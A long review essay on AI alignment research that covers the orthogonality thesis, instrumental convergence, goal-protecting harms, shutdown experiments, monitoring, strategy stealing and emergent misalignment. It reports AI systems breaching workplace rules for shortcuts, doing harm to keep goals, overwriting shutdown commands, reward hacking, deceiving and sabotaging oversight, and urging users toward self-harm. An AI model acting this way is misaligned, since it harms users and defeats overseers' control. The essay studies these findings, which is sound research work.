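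The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. They did so in 4 of 210 runs under ordinary conditions and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure could not work. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In another comparison, the rules permitted the shortcut and only its usefulness varied. The agents took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and in 1 of 210 when it wasn't.

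The last comparison is good evidence that usefulness affects what the agents do, but weaker evidence that the same subgoals appear under almost any goal, because three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases and two Gemini models accounted for 57. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

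The agents started with no knowledge of these workplaces and learned about them from the policies, logs and notes that the researchers had left in the files. In 69 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed as shortcuts aimed at completing the task, the agent opened the relevant policy or another document setting the limits before it took the shortcut. General skill was enough for the agents to pick up this local knowledge, but only because someone had written it down. In a real office, a new employee would learn much of it by talking to colleagues.

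Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, varied the goal more systematically, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They asked the model to compare pairs of goals and pairs of harms, and used its answers to rank the goals by importance and the harms by severity. Then they combined goals with harms so that the model had to either do the harm or lose the goal.

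The model leaned further towards harm when the goal was more important and further towards refusal when the harm was more severe. The sum of these two effects explained more than half of the variation in cases the researchers had held back from the analysis. So the model treated goals differently, but a single number for each goal, its importance, predicted much of the difference.

The model also did the harm less often the more it had to discover about the conflict. In some versions, the prompt set out the whole conflict, while in others the model had to search a simulated mailbox to find it. Jaipersaud and Creager trace the low rates in these settings mostly to runs in which the model neither did the harm nor clearly refused. Missing local facts can therefore hold back an agent that might have been willing to act on them. This protection may weaken as models get better at searching, and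 Qwen2.5 dates from 2024.

Training can greatly change the tendency without removing the knowledge behind it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in the later stages of its training. Each time, the model was given the same 76 tasks from the test in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025). The tasks cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted conduct. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind.

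| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning, at the peak | 46.1% |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning used problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. This training is unlikely to have removed the model's knowledge of shutdown, so the fall from 46.1 to 11.8 per cent probably reflects a change in how the model used its knowledge. The height of the peak is uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak. The test also measures what a model writes, which may not match what it would do.

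Experiments on shutdown itself are harder to interpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one in which models were asked to shut down while working on maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point to a follow-up analysis that attributes much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that substantially more evidence is needed to establish that people will have catastrophic difficulty shutting AI systems down.

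### Whether people could withhold the knowledge

If an agent needs certain knowledge to gain power, its developers might try to keep it from learning that knowledge. The best-known experiment of this kind concerns biological weapons. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, using a list of keywords and then an automatic classifier. After this filtering, they trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

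The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering also held up against attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 further steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. It was more than ten times as resistant as earlier methods, which try to suppress such knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

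Filtering is well suited to removing knowledge that appears in a small share of documents and that few customers need. It could easily produce an agent that knew nothing about deep-sea worms, but if the agent wanted to feed them, its ignorance might give it more reason to gather resources.

Knowledge of money, law, computers and people is much harder to remove because it appears throughout the training data, in novels and news reports as well as textbooks. Even if developers could remove it cleanly, they would lose most of what they want to sell, since a model that didn't understand why people pay their bills or how they persuade each other would be a poor assistant for almost any job. An agent with a search tool could also look much of it up.

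Developers have a better chance of withholding facts about their own precautions. Few customers need to know how a company monitors its AI systems, which actions trigger an alarm or who can switch a system off. A company could leave these facts out of the training data and store them on computers the AI can't access. The mailbox experiment gives some reason to think this would help, since the model did less harm when it had to discover more for itself.

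An agent could still infer from general knowledge that someone was probably monitoring it and that its computers had an off switch. Researchers also publish work on monitoring so that others can check and improve it. If a company uses its AI to write the monitoring software, the company can't easily keep the AI from knowing how the software works.

### How much current safety depends on limited ability

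Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. Its first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without people noticing. One limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's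 methods would detect a higher risk. They reviewed only the company's internal version of the report.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the premise that capable agents can pursue dangerous subgoals competently did not yet fully hold in July 2026. This partly supports Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor, because the models lacked some of the necessary abilities despite already having an enormous amount of general knowledge. But some of those abilities may depend on reliability over long tasks rather than on tacit knowledge.

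METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models that Anthropic's report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered most. People tend to learn this sort of judgement by working alongside others and seldom from a manual. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

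The tests were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also had to rely on past trends and on information from Anthropic. This makes limited ability an awkward basis for a safety argument, because a company has to keep showing that each new model still lacks the dangerous skills, and it needs harder tests every time. METR's reviewers had extensive non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

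## Why aligned targets may cost more to learn

If an AI's competence depends on its final goal, it matters which goals make it less competent. A paperclip maximiser would be less dangerous if it were less competent, but a less competent agent with human values could lose out to an efficient agent that cared only about its own influence.

Christiano (2015) raised this possibility in the discussion under the Arbital entry. He was surprised that some readers had voted the orthogonality thesis 99 per cent probable. He wrote that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news", and that orthogonality seemed much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

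Yudkowsky replied that he had not said 99 per cent lightly, and asked whether they were talking about the same thing. He questioned whether an agent with human values would be at a disadvantage if it thought 95 per cent as efficiently as its rivals and had equally good technology. He suggested that it should have no trouble colonising other galaxies or taking over the world suddenly, and not much trouble in a slower contest. Christiano agreed that a loss of that size would not be catastrophic, but he was less sure that the loss would be so small. He would not have been especially confident of that even if he had been unable to think of a single counterexample, because he thought the only robust argument for orthogonality concerns agents with unlimited computing power and doesn't address efficiency.

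Yudkowsky's argument in the entry is mostly aimed at people who expect every intelligent agent to end up caring about sentient life. Christiano has the opposite worry, and the entry acknowledges that it would be bad news for alignment if he were right.

### Three possible sources of a handicap

Christiano's longer reply on Arbital describes three ways in which orthogonality might fail.

One of Christiano's suggestions is that systems which simply want to spread and gain influence may have a built-in advantage. He imagines a powerful agent containing many processes, some of which are good at getting more of the agent's resources for themselves. An agent with a particular goal has to keep these processes in check. Similarly, the trustees of a large charity have to spend time making sure its fundraising department doesn't raise money mainly to hire more fundraisers, whereas owners who only wanted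 their company to grow could let its most successful department take over. Christiano allows that any competent behaviour may require this kind of discipline, in which case influence-seeking systems would need it too.

Another possibility is that useful learning methods work by controlling what a system senses, such as a reward signal, and that aiming them at anything else uses up a constant fraction of the system's resources. For example, an AI might be put in charge of keeping food cold in a cold store. If it cares only about the thermometer reading, it needs just one thermometer, but if it cares about the food, it also needs spares and a way to notice when a thermometer is wrong. Because the fraction is constant, the handicap would not shrink as the system became more capable.

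*Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* discusses Yudkowsky's more drastic worry that sensory readings can't distinguish good futures from bad ones, so an AI that cared only about its readings would be fatal even if its designers had intended that goal. The essay answers that designers should use reward to shape how an agent thinks, and needn't assume the agent will try to maximise it. That may be right, but it doesn't show how much extra training it takes to produce an agent that cares about the food.

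The remaining possibility is that a complex goal takes up more storage. In a large system, many small parts make decisions, and Christiano suggests that these decisions may have to reflect the system's goal. If each part can use a billionth of its storage to describe the goal, a million-bit goal would fit only into parts with at least 10¹⁵ bits, or about 125 terabytes. A 20-bit goal would fit into parts 50,000 times smaller. The complex goal could therefore guide only large-scale behaviour, unless the system used a larger share of its storage for it.

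A system could instead store a short reference to its goal, such as "whatever is written in the envelope". But a small part of the system that has only the reference can't act on the contents until it looks them up. Christiano adds that even the reference may take more space to store than the simplest goals.

Only the storage problem clearly separates human values from paperclips, because a paperclip maximiser would also have to restrain its internal processes and would also care about something beyond its sensors. This is little comfort, because an agent that wants only influence, or only a high reward reading that nobody can interrupt, still has reasons to take control from people.

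### How much a handicap matters in a race

To estimate the damage, Christiano imagines two projects, the more productive of which will take over the world. Productivity depends partly on luck, and he assumes it is log-normal with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so about two-thirds of projects fall between half and twice the typical level.

If the aligned project loses a fraction h of its productivity, its chance of winning is

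Φ( ln(1 − h) / (√2 × ln 2) ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The √2 is there because luck affects both projects. For a 5 per cent handicap, ln 0.95 is about −0.051 and the denominator is about 0.98, which gives Φ(−0.052), or 48 per cent. The same model gives these results for larger handicaps and for a race in which a single aligned project faces nine rivals without a handicap.

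| Productivity lost | Chance of beating one rival | Chance of beating nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 48% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 24% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

A handicap hurts the aligned project more when it has more rivals, because the winner of a large field usually has both good luck and no handicap. A 5 per cent handicap reduces the aligned project's chance of winning by about a twenty-fifth against one rival and by about a ninth against nine. An aligned project would be more likely to win if several of the ten were aligned.

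The result is also sensitive to the amount of luck. If the standard deviation were only 10 per cent, a project with a 5 per cent handicap would beat a single rival 35 per cent of the time. Christiano points out that luck tends to even out in a long contest. If the outcome depended on average log productivity over 100 independent rounds, each as variable as the original race, the same project would win 30 per cent of the time.

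Given his other views, Christiano guessed that a 5 per cent handicap might mean losing "tenths of a percent" of the value at stake, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic. He hoped a little coordination between the competitors would prevent even that loss.

He worried more that people would underestimate the losses. He wrote that it is easy to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 per cent as effective. In this model, a project that is 10 per cent as effective as a single rival would still win about once in a hundred races, while one that is 0.0001 per cent as effective would effectively never win. He therefore preferred to aim for a gap that shrinks to nothing as systems improve.

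Nobody has measured the handicap from any of Christiano's three sources. The storage problem looks small, since he claims only that complex goals need "at least slightly more work". The other two could be small or large.

### What Minecraft shows about training

Reinforcement learning already gives some goals an advantage over others. To beat the video game Minecraft, a player has to gather materials, make better and better tools, and finally kill a dragon. Rewarding an AI only for winning fails in practice. The AI is much more likely to win if its designers also reward it for exploring and finding new resources.

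An untrained agent almost never wins by accident. If winning took ten steps in a row and the agent had a one in ten chance of stumbling on each, it would win about once in ten billion games, and until its first win it would learn nothing from a reward given only for winning. If every step were rewarded, it would get its first reward after about ten games and could then work on the next step.

This shows that reinforcement learning, in practice, isn't equally good at every goal. Rewarding convergent subgoals can produce a more capable agent than rewarding the outcome the designers want. This difference fits the view that goals and intelligence are neither fully independent nor bound to converge.

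The extra rewards for collecting resources help an agent that doesn't yet know what the resources are for. A good human player who was paid only for killing the dragon would still collect wood and iron, because she would know their use. So the benefit of these rewards doesn't show that an agent with resources as its final goal plays better than an equally skilled agent that only wants to win. We also can't infer from the rewards what the trained agent wants. It might value resources for their own sake, see them as a means to winning, or have a habit of picking them up.

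The extra rewards may also teach the agent the wrong behavior. *From diamond mining to open world survival*, a project that uses Minecraft to study alignment, notes that advanced agents often score well on a badly specified reward at the expense of the outcome their designers intended. An agent rewarded for each new resource might keep digging and never fight the dragon.

A similar difficulty may have arisen in human evolution. People generally don't have a final goal of passing on as many of their genes as possible. They want food, sex, friends and status, and they love their children, and over most of human history these desires led them to pass on their genes anyway. Perhaps the simpler desires evolved more easily, or were easier for people to act on.

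The human case is also mildly encouraging. *Reward Function Design* says human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions do not lead to ruthless power-seeking. But it leaves the question of which reward functions would do the same for an AI to further research.

If designers have to reward resource gathering to get a capable agent, the agent is more likely to come to value resources for their own sake. Aligned targets have the further disadvantage that success is harder to detect. A program can check whether the dragon in Minecraft is dead, though that reward may come too rarely to be useful, but no program can reliably check whether someone has received good advice.

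### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano develops this last point in *What failure looks like* (2019). If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many approaches and keep the ones that work, because it is fairly easy to find out whether he has changed his mind. But if you want to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, you can't rely on trial and error. By the time anyone could see the result, it would be too late to try again, and people might still disagree about what it showed.

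Other pairs of goals have the same structure. A police force can reduce reported crime or actual crime, and a doctor can reassure patients or make them healthier. People already find the measurable goal easier to pursue. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this difference in difficulty, because it can test enormous numbers of strategies against anything measurable. Companies, governments and investors would then get better and better measured results, while people gradually lost the ability to steer society towards what they cared about.

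The hard-to-measure goals on his list are aligned targets, and the easy-to-measure ones are imperfect substitutes for them. So in this case, the aligned targets are harder to learn.

The difference is easy to miss because an AI can be excellent at learning facts. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that two minds that are very good at prediction will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to check their predictions against, while two minds that are very good at steering may pursue different outcomes. A paperclip maximiser that is wrong about the strength of steel will find out when something breaks, but if it is wrong about what its designers wanted, it will be corrected only if they notice and are still able to act.

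*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to be much use. The essay describes this as somewhat similar to the current situation.

Christiano also worries that training may find something other than the intended goal. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and any such system that understood its situation would do well in training because good results would bring it more influence. The intended goal is a narrower target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough for seeking influence to improve its results. Christiano responds that if a system is sophisticated enough but still has a slightly wrong idea of the goal, training can improve its score either by correcting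 the idea or by making the system seek influence slightly more.

*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* uses the economics of delegation to address a separate question, how much influence such systems could collect. Someone who does a delegated task usually knows more about it than the person who delegated it, and can use that knowledge to gain more than they would need to be paid. Economists call the extra gain an agency rent. If AI systems could extract hardly any rent from the people they worked for, they would have few resources for influencing the future. The size of the rent depends partly on the task and on what the AI knows that people don't. So Christiano's story works only if the unmeasured part of the work is large enough for an AI to profit from it.

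### Knowledge that people cannot check

An AI may have learned the relevant facts and still not use them as its designers would like. Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it themselves, or if the simplest model that gets checkable facts right would also supply it, and inaccessible otherwise. Most people can check what their bank statement says, but checking who really controls the account is harder. An AI that predicts what Alice will say next may have a detailed model of her thoughts, but its designers can test it only on what she says.

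Now suppose they train this AI to answer questions about what Alice is thinking. It could do well by translating its model of her thoughts into words, or by working out which answer the people checking it would find most convincing. If the AI understands its checkers well enough, the second method will score at least as highly as the first, and it may need less extra machinery, because the AI can already predict what people will say. On the other hand, an AI that reports what it believes may need less computation than one that works out the truth and then decides what to say.

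This part of the extra difficulty is getting an AI to act on what it knows. People who want an AI to promote human flourishing need to be able to tell reliably whether a plan would do so. But an agent can be dangerous with almost any long-term goal that training can convey and that influence would help it achieve. Some of these goals involve things that are easy to check, such as the number of paperclips in a warehouse or the account balance shown on a screen.

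People could decide to rely only on facts they can check, but this might leave them unable to compete. A company that based every decision on quick tests of easily measured results would neglect whatever it didn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and it might well get into trouble with regulators. A rival that took everything into account would soon overtake it.

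### Stealing the other side's strategy

A hopeful reply is that people can copy whatever a misaligned AI would do to gain influence and decide later how to use it, so they don't need to work out a distant future in advance. This reply relies on an assumption Christiano states in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Under this assumption, if people and their aligned systems began with 90 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 90 per cent of the influence.

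Christiano's arguments use the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that humans can gain as much influence over the future as an unaligned AI with similar resources by copying its strategy. This could fail if a winning strategy exists but people can't recognise it because the information they need is inaccessible. People may also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they mistakenly think it is a good idea.

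A training method may be better at some goals than others. It might produce AI systems that are superb at selling advertising but mediocre at improving schools. People who cared about schools would then fall behind, even if each system faithfully pursued the goal its owners gave it. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* describes a way to measure how much optimisation a goal takes. If the measure gives simple policies more weight at the start, goals that need more complex policies take more optimisation. Complex goals aren't automatically at a disadvantage, though, because "get rich, then ask people what they want" could be a fairly simple policy for a very complicated goal.

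Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, saw a tension between respecting users' wishes and winning a long contest. Users make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans for itself. Users may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he had in mind something more like a wish to acquire "flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than a wish to start a car company because car companies are said to be profitable. Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow wishes when arguing that his proposal was safe and on much broader ones when arguing that it was competitive.

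Christiano answered that the narrow wishes belong to one step in training. The AI that people finally use would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement would reflect everything that unaligned systems know about which resources are useful. The final AI would act on what users would want after reflection, even if they couldn't tell which resources would help them. If this worked, it would remove much of the tension, but the AI would need a good idea of what users would want on reflection before it started competing.

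### Gathering resources first and learning values later

The worm agent can postpone acquiring its goal-specific knowledge, because it can earn money and hire a ship before it knows which compound the worms prefer. An aligned agent might seem able to do the same. It doesn't need a theory of the ideal society to earn money, so it could collect resources now and leave people to decide what they want.

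But an aligned agent also has to care how it gets the resources. A second worm agent with the same task might use only means that people would accept on reflection. Both agents need a ship. They could rent one, buy the only boat in a fishing village from an owner who doesn't understand the contract, or break into a shipping company's computers and change a booking. The indifferent agent needs to know which option is cheapest and whether anyone will stop it. The aligned agent needs to know that buying the boat would ruin the village and that this matters, and it needs this kind of knowledge immediately, before it signs anything.

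The second agent would have fewer options even if it knew everything about what people value, because it would still refuse to break into the computers. Lacking that knowledge puts it at a further disadvantage, because it has to find out which options are acceptable and may turn down a good one when it is unsure.

The indifferent agent can't completely ignore people's objections either. If the villagers might call the police, it has to predict that. A good model of what makes people angry is useful for almost any goal, so the two agents need much of the same general knowledge. But the indifferent agent has no reason to learn about harms that nobody would notice or that nobody could do anything about, while these matter to the aligned agent as much as any others. They are also the harms that people are least able to teach an AI about by correcting its mistakes.

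An aligned agent could get by with knowing less by following a few cautious rules: obey the law, get consent, avoid anything that can't be undone, and ask when in doubt. A new employee at a bank works in much this way, without knowing what the bank will do with its profits in 20 years. These rules are far simpler than a full account of human values, which makes the reply much more plausible.

Asking questions still takes time. If the agent spends 5 per cent of its working time waiting for answers, it has roughly the 5 per cent handicap in Christiano's race, and its chance of beating a single rival is almost half. If it spends half its time waiting, that chance falls to about a quarter. The agent also has to know when to ask. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day and its users can answer 100 questions, it has to pick out the 1 per cent of decisions they would most want to hear about. It can't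 do this well without already knowing a good deal about what they care about.

The rule about keeping people in control raises the same problem. Christiano's example of a reasonable request is to make the user money and ensure that the user remains in control of the company and its profits. An agent can't postpone the second part until it is rich, because it has to know from the start what counts as control. A user who signs every document an AI gives her may still have very little control.

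Mistakes discovered late can also be harder for the aligned agent to correct. If the indifferent agent wrongly believes for two years that the worms prefer glucose, but learns the truth the day before production starts, it can still change the order. An aligned agent that discovers after two years that it has ruined a fishing village may be able to pay compensation, but it can't undo what the villagers went through in that time.

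## Whether AI systems' knowledge of human values removes the extra cost

One possible reply to the worry that aligned goals require more learning is that knowledge of human values is general knowledge, because any agent that predicts, serves or manipulates people needs it. For example, an agent that cheats a fishing village needs much of the same knowledge about the villagers as one that treats them fairly.

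An agent indifferent to human values has no reason to study harms that nobody would notice, but a language model learns about them before anyone gives it a goal, whatever that goal turns out to be. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and only later give it a job. Novels, diaries and court reports are full of secret cruelty and of what people think of it, so the model needs to know about such harms to predict the text well.

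An aligned agent needs more than knowledge of what people value. That knowledge must also govern what the agent does, including in situations unlike those in training. A burglar may know which heirlooms a family would most hate to lose and take them anyway. An accountant may be honest for years, then start falsifying the books when he joins a firm where everyone else does.

The philosophy paper *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly separates the question of whether a language model has internal representations from the question of whether it has dispositions to act. A model would need both in order to have goals and plans in the everyday sense.

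### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that OpenAI's GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky and his colleagues more hopeful, since they had often stressed how hard it would be to specify what people value. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further away from it. The wish comes true in a way that harms the mother, because the wisher forgot to say that she should be alive and unhurt.

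Barnett argues that people can access GPT-4's knowledge of human values by asking it questions. It usually gives a sensible answer when someone asks whether an outcome is good or bad, whereas an AI that merely understood people might lie about what they value or say nothing. He expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Designers could then use those judgments as the goal of another system. Barnett accepts that nobody expected advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, and he says he isn't claiming that GPT-4 cares about them.

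A year later, Barnett put more weight on how AI systems behave. He recalls that around 2015, many people expected designers to give an AI an exact goal, which it would follow literally, with terrible results. Language models instead usually do what their users mean.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini took a similar view in 2023. Thorstad reports that they think language models' moral understanding makes the models much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. He tried this with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by asking it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

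This is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do. The question made the moral problem obvious, and an agent that intended to infect people would have good reason to deny it.

Knowledge of values can also govern behaviour more directly. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents built around a language model that store their observations and goals as English sentences in text files, and these sentences directly affect what the agents do. Someone could write "treat the villagers fairly" in such a file and rely on the model's knowledge of fairness for the details. But this works only if the model responds to the sentence in the right way, and further training can change how it responds.

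Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thinks shaping what an AI prefers is much harder than shaping what it predicts. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get something complicated into the AI's preferences. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine, which might be useful but wouldn't solve the main problem.

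Barnett replied that this answered a claim he hadn't made. They still disagreed about whether an accessible account of human values makes the main problem easier. It might, because designers could then tell the system to ask a language model what is good. One participant objected that an instruction to call a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and that nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe.

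Other participants pointed out that a stranger on the telephone would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside the system could use all the information the system had. This advantage removes the delay an aligned agent would face if it had to keep asking people questions, but it doesn't explain why the agent would act on the answers.

### Short descriptions and pointers

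If training favours goals with short descriptions, it may favour misaligned ones. An instruction to make more paperclips is much shorter than a full account of fairness, friendship and everything else people value. Carlsmith discusses this argument in *Scheming AIs*, his 2023 report on systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many goals could give a system a reason to do that, so training might settle on the simplest one.

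The reply is that an AI's goal doesn't need to include a full account of human values if its world model already contains the concept. The goal can point to that concept instead. Since 20 bits are enough to pick out one concept from a million, pointing to human values might take no more bits than pointing to paperclips.

Suppose they do need more, say 40 bits instead of 20. An extra 20 bits is tiny in a model with billions of weights, and Carlsmith suspected that differences in simplicity would be small. But under the rule that halves a program's probability for each extra bit, the longer goal would start about a million times (2²⁰) less likely. Evidence from training could make up for this. If each example favoured the longer goal by two to one, 20 examples would cancel the difference.

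No number of examples would be enough if the simpler goal produced the same behaviour in training, as it might in Christiano's influence-seeking systems. The size of the handicap therefore matters less than whether the two goals produce different behaviour in training. It also isn't clear that training follows the halving rule.

A better world model need not favour the aligned target. It makes human values easier to point to, but also other goals, including "whatever the person checking will approve of". Whether it favours the aligned target depends on how long a description that target still needs compared with the others.

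Writers on AI risk also disagree about how accurate the pointer must be. Yudkowsky has suggested that small changes to an exact description of worthwhile happiness would quickly destroy most of its value. For example, a future without boredom might repeat one excellent experience for ever. Katja Grace has objected that his examples are rather particular kinds of small change. People's values differ slightly, after all, and few would expect a neighbour's ideal future to be worthless.

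All of these arguments predate the experiments below, which began in 2025 and show how some kinds of training affect the rest of a model's behaviour.

### What a model learns from bad code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) took well-behaved language models and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a small set of about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

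According to Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the models were trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

The educational version also teaches the model to write insecure code, so the important factor seems to be what the code suggests about whoever is writing it. A model can infer this only if it knows that planting security flaws in a stranger's program is wrong, and knows what else a person who did so might do. Its knowledge of human values may therefore make general malice easier to learn, just as it makes general decency easier to learn.

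In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones.

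Wang and colleagues also got the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. A reward is a number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written examples. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for that representation with a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into 2.1 million features. One feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes only about 21 bits, so this is close to the pointer described in the simplicity argument. But any other feature, including one for honesty if the model has one, takes the same number of bits to pick out.

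Wang and colleagues also summarise a study by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others, who found that a model with 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent. They could produce emergent misalignment with a very simple change to a single table of weights. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, specifying such a change would take about 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

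### Why general misconduct can be easier than narrow misconduct

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a model trained on bad medical advice becomes generally misaligned more easily than it learns to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that this comparison used measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights is enough to fit the training data well, and stable if small disturbances don't spoil the fit.

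Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this by raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They looked for a version that had learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no meaningful example. Their search was limited to one model and one dataset.

This finding compares two misaligned targets, so it gives no direct reason to think that bad conduct is easier to learn than good conduct. A general rule such as "give bad advice" may be simpler than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", because the narrow rule needs an exception. The same reasoning could also favour aligned targets, since "be honest" is simpler than "be honest unless nobody can check".

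It also matters a great deal which model is trained. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues applied the same training method to eight models and 13 datasets, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the training used up:

Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

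A behaviour that rose from 20 to 60 per cent of answers would score 0.5, because 60 is halfway from 20 to 100. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Training on good answers to the same questions produced scores near zero.

Both extreme results are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method could modify only part of it, so its score may reflect the method's limits more than the model's values.

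A single misalignment rate can also leave out a lot about how a model's behavior changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, but it increased discrimination. Deception rose in every model and was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

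### When cheating on tests spreads to other behaviour

Models can learn to cheat in ordinary training, without artificial lessons such as insecure code or bad advice. A model rewarded for passing automatic tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to reward hack in realistic training also became misaligned in other ways.

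*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) replicates this effect in a simple open-source setting, with four or five training runs per condition. Reward hacking increased misalignment when the researchers took no precautions. Making the tests more robust reduced misalignment, as did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting. As with the educational code, changing the context changed what the model learned from the same behaviour.

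The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training the model on synthetic documents to give it a belief, instead of using a prompt. Its behaviour in later tests suggested that it had acquired the belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. A model can apparently pass tests of what it believes without that belief controlling how it generalises from its training.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found milder effects. Models they trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned.

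### How cheaply good conduct can be restored

If a model can learn general misconduct from little training, it may also need little training to behave well again. Wang and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then on secure code. After 35 steps of four secure examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice instead of secure code reduced them to 0.5 per cent, and both methods used fewer than 200 good examples.

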